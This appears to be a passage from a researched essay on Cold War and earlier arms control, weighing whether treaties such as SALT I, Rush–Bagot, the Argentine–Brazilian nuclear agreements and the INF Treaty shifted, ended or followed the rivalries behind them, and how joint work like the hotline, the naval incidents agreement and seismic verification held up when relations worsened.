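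Dodge's evidence on cheating is stronger, and it qualifies the argument that the naval treaties needed no inspectors, because outsiders could count large ships but not weigh them. Germany announced the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but Dodge reports that it displaced 41,700, which the British began to realize only when they questioned survivors of its sinking. The heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper* exceeded its official 10,000 tons by almost half. Dodge wrongly counts Germany among the countries bound by the Washington treaty. Germany's limits came from the 1919 peace settlement and later agreements with Britain. But several Japanese cruisers were also well over the limit, so the weakness was not confined to Germany.

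### What SALT I capped

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, when they were close to parity in missiles but not in what the missiles could carry. The United States had already tested multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets, but the Soviet Union had not. In 1970 each side proposed a MIRV ban that suited itself. The American version prohibited testing, which would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a working system, and required inspections that Moscow was certain to refuse. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment but allowed the tests that Soviet engineers still needed. Neither side compromised, and the agreements of May 1972 did not limit MIRVs.

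The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched missiles. The Soviet Union could have up to 2,358 and the United States 1,710. The agreement did not limit long-range bombers, in which the United States was well ahead. The companion ABM Treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of its two permitted sites.

The launcher limits held, and warheads multiplied underneath them. The American figures here are the Pentagon's own approximate counts, which include bomber weapons, as is the Soviet figure for 1981:

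| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed in 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Missile launchers in early 1981 | about 1,630 | about 2,350 |
| Strategic warheads in 1972 | just under 6,000 | about 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads in early 1981 | about 9,000 | about 7,000 |

Dodge, drawing on the Congressional Research Service, puts the Soviet warhead total above 10,000 by the late 1980s. Most of the growth came from MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on a single missile. The Soviet Union replaced 308 of its older heavy missiles with SS-18s, which could carry up to ten warheads each, so those launchers alone could deliver about 3,000 warheads without any new silos. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of nearly 500 submarine missiles.

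SALT I stopped only one part of the arms race. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that Schelling approved of the 1972 agreements but wrote in 1985 that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". He thought negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected what might make a disarming first strike possible, such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available for each target.

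### Maurer: the move was the point

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that moving the competition elsewhere was much of what American leaders wanted from limits. The Soviet Union had larger armies, and from the 1940s Washington tried to make up for them with technology. Early American proposals would have frozen the US lead in nuclear weapons, and Moscow rejected them because the intention was obvious. Once the Soviet Union had drawn level in numbers, around 1970, the United States could offer terms that looked equal but still favoured the American side, because it expected to win a contest in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing.

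Maurer describes three ways in which the agreements did this. One was to slow a contest until the United States was ready for it. The ABM Treaty slowed the contest in missile defence at a time when, Maurer reports, the Soviet Union was making rapid progress and Congress was reluctant to pay for an American system. Defense Secretary Laird had accepted the treaty on those grounds. He told senators in June 1972 that he would "vigorously pursue" missile-defence technology under it, and when President Reagan proposed a large programme in 1983, the research base for it already existed.

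Agreements could also push the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. The INF Treaty allowed aircraft and ships to carry cruise missiles of any range, and the Americans had a better navy and air force and more useful allies.

The third way bears most on SALT. A cap on launchers stopped the Soviet Union from answering better American missiles with more missiles of its own. Laird made this case to President Nixon in private, saying that the United States could keep improving the accuracy of its Minuteman missiles cheaply because "we have the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union".

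The documents are good evidence of what Laird wanted but weaker evidence that his plan worked, and Maurer admits that for a time it didn't. The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years, until the first Soviet tests in 1973. Soviet missiles were bigger, so once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology, they could fit more warheads on each missile. In 1974 Kissinger, who had run the negotiations, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, did limit MIRVs, but the Senate never approved it, and conservative critics objected that it failed to limit the size of Soviet missiles.

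According to Maurer, the benefit came only with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, which required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy missiles and to cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly 50 per cent. The United States had no heavy missiles to give up. But this was 19 years after SALT I, and the Soviet Union was about to collapse, so it is difficult to credit a strategy from 1972 with the agreement.

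### Gray, Trachtenberg and Dodge: the wrong side gained

Some American critics accept that the competition moved but think it moved in Moscow's favour. The late strategist Colin Gray laid the foundations for their view in a 1992 book, which argued that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". He thought the hostility that makes limits seem necessary also stops rivals from accepting any that matter, while states that trust each other can agree to limits but don't need them.

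Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that the SALT agreements had simply recorded the nuclear balance as it stood. He attributed Soviet weapons to five-year plans, a political quarrel with the United States and a belief that nuclear war could happen and was worth preparing to survive. He estimated that Soviet military effort grew at about 4 per cent a year under Leonid Brezhnev, whatever the Americans did. His one exception was the ABM Treaty, which he wrote suited Moscow because it closed off a contest in advanced technology in which the Soviet Union was nearly a decade behind.

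This is the opposite of Maurer's account, though the two men are partly talking about different things. Gray means the state of the technology, in which the United States led, while Maurer means what each government was likely to deploy, and Congress stood in the way of American deployment. No one can establish from documents whether later Congresses would have paid for a national defence system. If so, the treaty gave away a real advantage. Otherwise, it limited Soviet defences in exchange for American ones that nobody was going to build.

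In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, extends Gray's argument to the present. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so the two sides have no common idea of stability that a treaty could express. He would still talk to Russia and China, but not negotiate with them. His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that a ban on nationwide defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles, but the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles in their silos came after the treaty.

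Dodge gives the fullest version of this argument. She argues that the Soviet Union used the talks to hold back the United States where it was strong, above all in missile defence, while keeping room for its own missiles. She cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general who worked on arms control, to whom the American push for the ABM Treaty was a "pleasant surprise" because it freed money for missiles. William Odom, an American general and student of the Soviet military, concluded that the treaty left the Soviet Union with considerably more offensive warheads than it would otherwise have had. Dodge also quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on Soviet spending, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The Soviet Union later broke the ABM Treaty too, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

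Detinov's testimony is the best evidence on this side because he took part in the Soviet decisions. It shows that at least some people in Moscow saw the treaty much as Laird did, as a way to compete better.

The American stock of strategic warheads rose by about half between 1972 and 1981, which contradicts Dodge's claim that the United States stopped its build-up while Soviet forces grew. Both sides expanded, though the Soviet increase was larger and started from a lower base.

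She also argues that adversaries arm for their own reasons, with little regard for what the United States does. This fits badly with her claim that an American decision to forgo missile defences led the Soviet Union to build more missiles than it otherwise would have. That claim describes a Soviet response to American behaviour, even if a greedier one than American negotiators had hoped for. Gray was more consistent, because he said the idea that American decline had encouraged Soviet effort lacked evidence.

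Gray also gives the best answer to Trachtenberg's point about timing. He noted that a new strategic weapon takes five to ten years to go from design to deployment. The Soviet missiles with multiple warheads began to enter service in 1974 and 1975, so work on them must have started before the two countries signed the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government had approved work on one of them, the SS-18, in 1969. The treaty may have affected how many of these missiles the Soviet Union built, but it cannot explain why it developed them.

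Dodge also points to timing. Supporters of the ABM Treaty had warned that leaving it would set off an arms race, but a few months after the United States announced its withdrawal, the two countries agreed to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. This counts against the simplest form of the warning. It is weaker evidence about 1972, because Russia in 2002 was poor and on fairly good terms with the United States, and Dodge herself attributes much of the Russian reduction after the Cold War to economic collapse.

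### Compared with what?

All these critics compare the years after an agreement with the years before it. It would be fairer to compare them with the same years without the agreement, but for SALT the evidence for that comparison is fragmentary. Soviet intercontinental missile launchers rose from about 300 in 1966 to about 1,500 in 1971. If they had kept increasing at that rate, about 240 a year, the five years of the Interim Agreement would have added 1,200 more, each able to carry a missile with several warheads. Defenders of SALT can cite this projection. However, Soviet construction had already slowed sharply in the year before the signing, which supports Gray's claim that the negotiators wrote down what the two sides had finished doing anyway.

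A competition that moves can still become cheaper or less dangerous. The shift from battleships to cruisers saved money and made war no more likely, but the shift from launchers to warheads was worse. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos with one warhead apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires 100 missiles can destroy only 50, so it disarms itself faster than its enemy. If every missile carries ten warheads instead, the same 100 missiles carry 1,000 warheads and can destroy 500 silos containing 5,000. Striking first then becomes attractive, which is the fear Schelling had hoped arms control would remove. Submarines reduced the danger, since about half of American warheads were at sea by 1980. Still, limiting only launchers probably gave each side more reason to fill each launcher with warheads, and made each one a more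 tempting target.

An agreement can also serve both sides, which would explain why Laird and Detinov were each pleased with the same treaty. Cameron thinks the two superpowers shared a larger aim than a stable nuclear balance, which was to keep their leading positions in the world while other states, above all West Germany, considered nuclear weapons and allies on both sides grew restless. The test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and SALT I all helped them keep those positions.

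Cameron argues that the race in technology continued partly because the agreements depended on it. American presidents had to convince allies that the United States would still defend them, and sceptics at home that it still could, so they kept improving its forces while they negotiated. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defended the test ban in the Senate, he argued that it might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests the treaty still allowed. If Cameron is right, trying to ban the new technologies as well might have lost the support that made any agreement possible, or led an ally to build its own bomb. He has good evidence that presidents made this trade-off in the 1960s, but his explanation of why SALT I left out MIRVs relies more on inference, since the Pentagon also wanted them for its own reasons.

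The best test of these arguments would be a record of weapons that a government had firmly decided to build and then dropped because of an agreement. The naval treaties left such a record in the half-finished hulls of 1922. SALT I left much less evidence of this kind. The United States abandoned a missile-defence site in Montana during construction, but nobody has produced a comparable list of missile silos that the Soviet Union planned to dig after 1972 and didn't.

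## Has arms control ended rivalries, or followed their end?

The naval treaties and SALT I capped some weapons, but supporters of the ending view also claim that arms control can end the rivalry itself. One way to test this would be to record which of many rivalries produced arms control agreements, and when, and see whether those rivalries ended sooner than the rest. Political scientists have studied the end of rivalries with statistics since the 1990s, but the studies closest to this question leave arms control out as a cause. They are still useful because they show what else may end a rivalry, which a treaty's supporters have to rule out before they credit the treaty.

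### What the statistical studies measured

Goertz and Diehl (1995), in *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, started from the idea that only a dramatic change in two states' surroundings can break a settled pattern of conflict. They compared the dates on which enduring rivalries began and ended with the dates of large political shocks, meaning world wars, transfers of territory, shifts in the distribution of power, civil wars and national independence. They used descriptive statistics and event history analysis, which estimates how likely something is to happen in a given year if it has not happened yet. They concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to begin or end, with the strongest effects from world wars, civil wars and independence. A shock does not guarantee that a rivalry will end, since France and Germany remained rivals after the First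 World War and reconciled only after the Second.

Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, treated the end of a rivalry as a bargain between leaders who have more than one goal. He used a single model to test the effects of security threats, the importance of the disputed issue, democracy, changes of regime and political shocks on 63 enduring rivalries. He found that domestic politics and the importance of the issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. The results for shocks and security threats depended on how he measured them, and some causes seemed to have different effects before and after the Second World War.

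Bennett also found that rivalries become more likely to end as they get older. In a model of the type he used, the yearly risk that a rivalry will end after lasting *t* years is

*h*(*t*) = *a* × *t*ᵏ⁻¹ × *e*ᵇˣ,

where *a* sets the general level of risk, *x* is a condition that can change from year to year, such as democratisation, and *b* is the strength of its effect. If *k* is 1, age makes no difference. If *k* is greater than 1, the risk rises with age, which is what Bennett found.

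That result makes it easy to overstate a treaty's effect. If a rivalry's yearly risk of ending is 0.002 times its age, so that *k* is 2, a ten-year-old rivalry has about a 26 per cent chance of ending within ten years, and a thirty-year-old rivalry about 50 per cent. If rivals usually quarrel for a generation before they negotiate, many rivalries will end soon after an arms agreement even if the agreements have no effect.

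Earlier research had linked arms races to war, but both tend to happen between rivals, so the link might have been a by-product of rivalry. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl compared pairs of states with and without a rivalry and found that arms races raised the risk of war only between rivals. This gives rivals a reason to slow an arms race, but it doesn't show that slowing one would end the rivalry.

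Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, asked the reverse question, whether having a rival changes a state's support for arms control. He sorted 1,178 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted after the Cold War by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control, and used each state's votes to measure its support. Across about 136,000 votes by 169 countries, he found practically no difference between states with a rival and states without one. He had decided in advance that a less favourable vote on one resolution in a hundred would be a meaningful difference, and his estimate was precise enough to make even that unlikely. This finding counts against Gray's claim that states refuse limits whenever they feel threatened. Risse explains that a threat gives a state more reason to avoid limits on its own weapons, but also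 more reason to want limits on its rival's.

The balance changes if one rival is much stronger. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, found that smaller states with a major power as a rival supported arms control less in General Assembly votes, and he argues that major powers can shape agreements to spare themselves. The dissertation version of this analysis puts the difference at a less favourable vote on about two resolutions in a hundred. It found no clear effect when both rivals were major powers, but the data include only seven such powers and the estimate is imprecise. The resolutions are also not binding, so a state that votes for restraint may still refuse a treaty.

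*Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the end of the First World War to find the conditions under which agreements between adversaries succeed. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions associated with an outcome. In this study, great-power rivalry is one of the conditions, and the outcome is whether the agreement succeeds or fails.

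None of these studies measures the effect of arms control on the end of a rivalry. A researcher could try by matching the agreements that Bernauer and colleagues list with the dates when rivalries ended. The result would be hard to interpret because governments choose when to sign.

### Why peace after a treaty proves little

Rivals may sign an arms agreement because their relations are already improving. If the rivalry then ends, that improvement may explain both events. A made-up example shows how much this selection problem can exaggerate the effect of agreements.

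Suppose there are 200 rivalries. In 100 of them, relations are already thawing, and half of these rivalries will end within ten years whether or not the rivals sign an arms agreement. In the other 100, relations are frozen, and only a tenth will end in that time. Of the thawing pairs, 60 sign an agreement, compared with 10 of the frozen pairs.

| | Signed | Of these, rivalry ended | Did not sign | Of these, rivalry ended |
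|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing relations | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Frozen relations | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All rivalries | 70 | 31 (44%) | 130 | 29 (22%) |

In this hypothetical case, rivalries with an agreement ended twice as often as those without one, although the agreements had no effect. The difference disappears if we compare thawing pairs only with thawing pairs and frozen pairs only with frozen pairs. This comparison is difficult with real rivalries because a thaw consists partly of leaders' private judgements, and historians often identify one by the start of negotiations.

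Selection can also make agreements look useless. Some rivals negotiate because a crisis has frightened them, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the most dangerous rivals are the most eager to sign, their rivalries may last longer than average even though the agreements help end them.

Rivals may also sign an agreement after their rivalry has ended. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* summarises research on states whose rivalry has recently ended. Their leaders may be confident that the danger has passed, but other governments and people at home cannot easily tell whether the rivalry is over or only quiet. A pact helps to convince them that it is over, and it can improve relations with countries that had sided with the former enemy. Non-aggression pacts do not limit weapons, but an arms treaty could serve the same purpose,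 perhaps better, since opening a factory to foreign inspectors is a bigger concession than promising peace.

Tracing the order of events in individual cases avoids some of this problem. If a treaty was signed after relations improved, it cannot have started the improvement, though it may have helped sustain it. Nor can a treaty have formalized the end of a rivalry that continued for many decades after the signing, though something other than the treaty may have ended it.

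### The Great Lakes, 1817

The War of 1812 left Britain and the United States with rival fleets on the lakes along the border with British Canada. On Lake Ontario the British had launched the *St Lawrence*, a ship of 112 guns, and the Americans were building two ships to match it when news of peace arrived. In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes that limited each side to one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. The Senate approved the arrangement a year later. It had no inspectors, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

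The rivalry between Britain and the United States went on for about eighty years. A convention of 1818 fixed the border along the 49th parallel as far as the Rocky Mountains but left the Oregon country beyond them open to both. In 1837 a force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamer, the *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Militias gathered on the Maine border in 1839, and the two countries did not settle that part of the border until 1842. They divided Oregon in 1846 after talk of war. During the American Civil War a Union warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and Britain sent about 11,000 soldiers to Canada. As late as 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened Britain over Venezuela's border. British governments settled most of their remaining disputes with Washington, and stopped treating the United States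 as a likely enemy, only after that.

Neither side kept strictly to the limits. Britain armed extra vessels on the lakes during the Canadian rebellions, and the US Navy launched the *Michigan*, an iron steamer of nearly 600 tons, in 1843. In 1864, after Confederates based in Canada raided across the border, the United States gave notice that it would leave the agreement, but it withdrew the notice the following March.

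The agreement's defenders can point out that in the crises of 1839, 1846 and 1861 neither country had a battle fleet on the lakes that a nervous commander could have used. Building one would have taken months and been easy to see from the other shore, which gave diplomats time. If the absence of fleets prevented even one small naval clash, the agreement may have helped keep the peace long enough for other causes to end the rivalry.

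Sceptics can reply that the fleets would have gone without an agreement. Both navies had stopped building and begun laying up their ships before Rush and Bagot exchanged notes. Napoleon's defeat had removed the main causes of the war, which had grown out of Britain's efforts to control trade and find sailors while it fought France. Britain also had little hope of winning a shipbuilding race across an ocean against a country with its own timber and yards on the lakes. The military competition moved ashore, where Britain built a citadel at Quebec, a fort at Kingston and a canal to supply the fort without passing American guns. The rivalry ended after the two sides had settled their borders, the United States had become too strong for Britain to oppose in North America, and Britain had begun to worry about the German navy.

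The evidence suggests that the agreement contributed a little to the end of the rivalry. At very little cost, it kept a local arms race from restarting, but the eighty-year gap is too long and the other causes are too strong to credit it with ending the rivalry. Still, it seems to have done more than record that end.

The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817 also complicates a common lesson from naval history. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, quotes the historian Robert Kaufman's conclusion that "arms limitation will fail without corresponding political détente". Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense, recommends the Washington conference of 1921–22 as a partial model because it joined naval limits to a Nine-Power Treaty meant to stop the powers from competing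 over China. But the naval limits of 1922 lasted less than fifteen years despite the accompanying political agreement, whereas those of 1817 outlasted several crises in which war seemed possible. Rush and Bagot did negotiate during a thaw, so Kaufman may be right that rivals need one to sign an agreement, but they evidently don't always need one to maintain it, at least when the limits require little sacrifice and neither side badly wants the weapons back.

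### Argentina and Brazil, 1979–1991

Argentina and Brazil fought a war in the 1820s and then competed for influence over their smaller neighbours for a century and a half. By the late 1970s both had military governments. Both were developing nuclear technology and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without the bomb. Nobody has shown that either government had decided to build nuclear weapons, but each had reason to wonder whether the other had.

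Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel at the time was over the huge Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River. Argentina feared that it would ruin plans for its own dam downstream. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Two years later, when Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands, Brazil stayed formally neutral but supported the Argentine claim and looked after Argentine interests in London.

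Defeat in that war discredited the Argentine generals, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983. Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985 under José Sarney. That November the two presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working group. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret and no international inspector had visited. Sarney showed Alfonsín a Brazilian enrichment site in April 1988. In 1990 their successors renounced every kind of nuclear explosive, and in July 1991 the two countries agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

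Judging by these dates, the agency looks like a product of the new friendship. The river dispute had ended twelve years before ABACC was created, both countries had replaced their military rulers, and in March 1991 they had joined Paraguay and Uruguay in founding a common market. Both also wanted to reassure foreign suppliers of technology and credit, who by then worried more about the nuclear programmes than the two neighbours did. A joint inspectorate was a good way to show outsiders that the rivalry had ended, as a non-aggression pact can be.

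But this argument leaves out the nuclear contacts before 1991. Argentina and Brazil signed their cooperation agreement in 1980, when generals still ruled both countries and more than three years before Argentina held elections. In November 1983 the outgoing Argentine government told Figueiredo about its enrichment programme before it told the public, and Sarney gave Alfonsín similar notice of Brazil's in 1987. Without such warnings, each announcement could have given the other country's armed forces a reason to go further. The visits also helped the two civilian presidents, who did not fully control their navies and nuclear agencies and could use the promise of openness to find out what they were doing.

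The early nuclear contacts therefore plausibly helped the thaw along, and ABACC made permanent the cooperation that had depended on a few presidents. But this one case cannot show how far the thaw would have gone without the nuclear steps, because Bennett's two leading causes were also present. The two countries had settled their most serious dispute, and both had changed regimes.

### Washington and Moscow, 1979–1991

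The INF Treaty had its origins in NATO's response to the SS-20, a Soviet missile that entered service in the late 1970s. It was mobile, carried three warheads and could hit any target in Western Europe but not the continental United States. West European governments feared that Moscow could threaten them without threatening America, and that an American president might then hesitate to defend them. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet leaders refused to give up missiles they had already deployed in exchange for American missiles that had not been deployed, and they left the talks in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

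| Date | Arms control | Political change |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Talks resume in Geneva | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit outlines deep cuts but fails over missile defence | |
| January–February 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to settle the INF question separately from missile defence | Gorbachev proposes contested elections inside the Communist Party |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty | |
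| 1988 | INF Treaty enters into force | Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan; Gorbachev announces a cut of 500,000 troops |
| 1989 | The new Bush administration reviews its policy, and talks slow down | Communist governments in Eastern Europe fall |
| 1990 | NATO and Warsaw Pact states sign a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe | Germany unites |
| July 1991 | The two countries sign START I | Warsaw Pact dissolves |
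| December 1991 | | Soviet Union dissolves |

Edelman writes that the INF and START agreements came about largely because the original dispute, over control of Europe, had receded as a result of domestic changes in the Soviet Union. This explanation fits START I well, because by the time it was signed in July 1991, Germany had united inside NATO and the Soviet Union had given up its hold on Eastern Europe. It fits the INF Treaty less well. When that treaty was signed in December 1987, Soviet troops were still stationed across Eastern Europe, the Berlin Wall was standing, and no Soviet leader had offered to remove either.

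A stronger argument for the same conclusion compares how successive Soviet leaders responded to the same proposal. Leonid Brezhnev's government rejected the zero option in 1981, and Gorbachev accepted an even broader version in 1987. The Soviet leadership had changed more than the proposal, so the new leadership looks like the cause of the treaty. The main rival explanation is NATO's deployments, because by 1987 Moscow could get American missiles removed in exchange for its own. But those missiles had been arriving for more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had responded by leaving the negotiations. The deployments probably made the deal worthwhile for Moscow, but it still took a different kind of Soviet leader to accept it. Jervis reached much the same judgement at the time.

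Even if political change in Moscow produced the treaty, the treaty could still have affected what came next. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles against 846 for the United States, and it had to let American inspectors watch. A government that planned to deceive the West would have given up a lot by accepting these terms, so Americans could learn more about Gorbachev from his acceptance than from his speeches. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. When asked about the phrase in Moscow in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time. Gorbachev could also point out to his own hardliners that his concessions had removed the Pershing II missiles, which could have reached targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and that the United States had not exploited his openness. A year after the signing, he announced large cuts in Soviet forces without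 asking for anything in return.

Edelman is sceptical about treaties but quotes the theory behind this argument. Schelling and Halperin had answered the objection that weapons merely reflect conflicts by saying there is "feedback between our forces and the conflicts that they simultaneously reflect and influence". On that reasoning, a change in Soviet politics made the treaty possible, and the treaty then strengthened the leader making the change.

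It is uncertain how much the treaty strengthened Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush spent the first months of 1989 reconsidering whether to trust him, which suggests that the treaty had not convinced Washington the rivalry was ending. American leaders were convinced mostly by political events, above all Gorbachev's refusal to send troops when the East European governments fell. He might have been more fearful, and so readier to use force, if American missiles had still been arriving in West Germany, but no one can test this.

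According to *How Rivalries End*, the end of the Cold War surprised many, if not all, observers and participants, who had assumed that the division between East and West would last. So it is unlikely that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987 because they knew the rivalry was nearly over. This weakens one form of the selection problem, in which governments sign because they foresee peace, but not the simpler form, in which relations had already begun to improve for other reasons.

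There is therefore a reasonable case that the INF Treaty helped end the Cold War, as one of several steps that depended on Soviet political change. There is almost no such case for START I, because the two governments didn't sign it until the contest over Europe was finished, although its main limits, 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side, dated from the Reykjavik summit of 1986. START I was more useful after the Cold War. The Soviet Union's breakup left nuclear weapons in four new states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in accepting the treaty's limits and agreed to give up the weapons on their soil.

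Edelman points out that agreement became relatively easy once the ideological conflict had ended. The goodwill lasted long enough to produce the 2002 warhead agreement. He dates the steep decline in relations from 2003, and by 2019 the INF Treaty had collapsed. Anyone who says that the 1987 and 1991 treaties helped end the rivalry has to either treat today's hostility between Washington and Moscow as a new rivalry or accept that the old one had only paused.

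## What joint work have rivals built on agreements, and did it survive worse relations?

Those who see arms control as a basis for cooperation think it can succeed without ending a rivalry, provided it creates joint work that the two sides keep doing when relations get worse. Ideally, that work also makes further joint work easier. The United States and the Soviet Union tried several kinds of joint work, and their relations worsened often enough to test each kind.

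### The hotline and the navies

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Khrushchev had his final answer read on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, or hotline, which began working that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text gave each side time to translate properly and think before replying.

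The hotline first mattered in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were only going to investigate, so the Soviets did not have to guess their purpose. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the fighting.

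Meanwhile, the two navies were having dangerous encounters. Ships shadowed each other closely, crews aimed guns at passing vessels, and aircraft flew low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past an American aircraft carrier.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 gave American and Soviet captains and pilots rules for encounters at sea. Ships watching another ship had to stay far enough away not to risk a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at another ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots had to take care near ships and could not stage mock attacks on them. Each side also had to warn shipping, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger it. The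 agreement set no minimum distance and did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail.

Unusually, the navies handled complaints under the agreement through their attachés instead of their foreign ministries. Once a year, delegations of officers from both sides met to review the incidents one by one, often with photographs. American officers reported that serious incidents became much rarer.

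### October 1973

In June 1973, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a much grander document, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised to avoid military confrontations, not to threaten each other or each other's allies, and to begin "urgent consultations" if nuclear war seemed possible. The agreement created no commission or procedure and did not say what would count as a breach.

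Egypt and Syria attacked Israel less than four months later. Soviet leaders knew about the attack a few days in advance but did not consult Washington. Both superpowers flew weapons to their clients. On 24 October Brezhnev warned that he might send Soviet troops to the region without the United States, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert without consulting him. The two governments exchanged messages throughout and helped arrange a ceasefire, but they would very probably have done both without the June agreement.

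By the end of October 1973, nearly a hundred Soviet ships and about sixty American ones were manoeuvring near each other in the eastern Mediterranean. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was only seventeen months old, yet the crews mostly kept to it, and no collision widened the crisis. Commanders on both sides had their own reasons for caution, so the agreement does not fully explain the restraint. But its text was specific enough for a captain to know what he was supposed to do that day, unlike the text of the other agreement.

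The naval reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The navies postponed the 1985 meeting, however, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. The agreement made accidents less likely, but it did not stop governments from deliberately taking risks for political reasons. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there. In 2016 Russian jets flew very low past an American destroyer, the *Donald Cook*, in the Baltic.

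### Measuring each other's bombs

A more demanding kind of joint work grew out of a technical argument. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force for sixteen years, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure a test from far away. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the shock it sends through the ground, with a formula of roughly this form:

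*m* = *a* + 0.8 log₁₀ *Y*.

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so *a* is higher there. If it is 0.35 higher and an analyst mistakenly uses the Nevada value, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 150 × 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 410 kilotons. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many American seismologists thought this accusation resulted from this kind of error.

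Private scientists acted first. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each country's test site, and by July American instruments were running in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused its tests at the time, and when it resumed them in February 1987, it made the Americans switch the instruments off during each explosion. The stations could still record how the local rock carried other shocks. Their presence also showed that Moscow would let foreigners work in an area it had kept closed.

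The two governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method required a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled outwards, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Each side could compare this result with its seismic estimate. Negotiators used the experience to write new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

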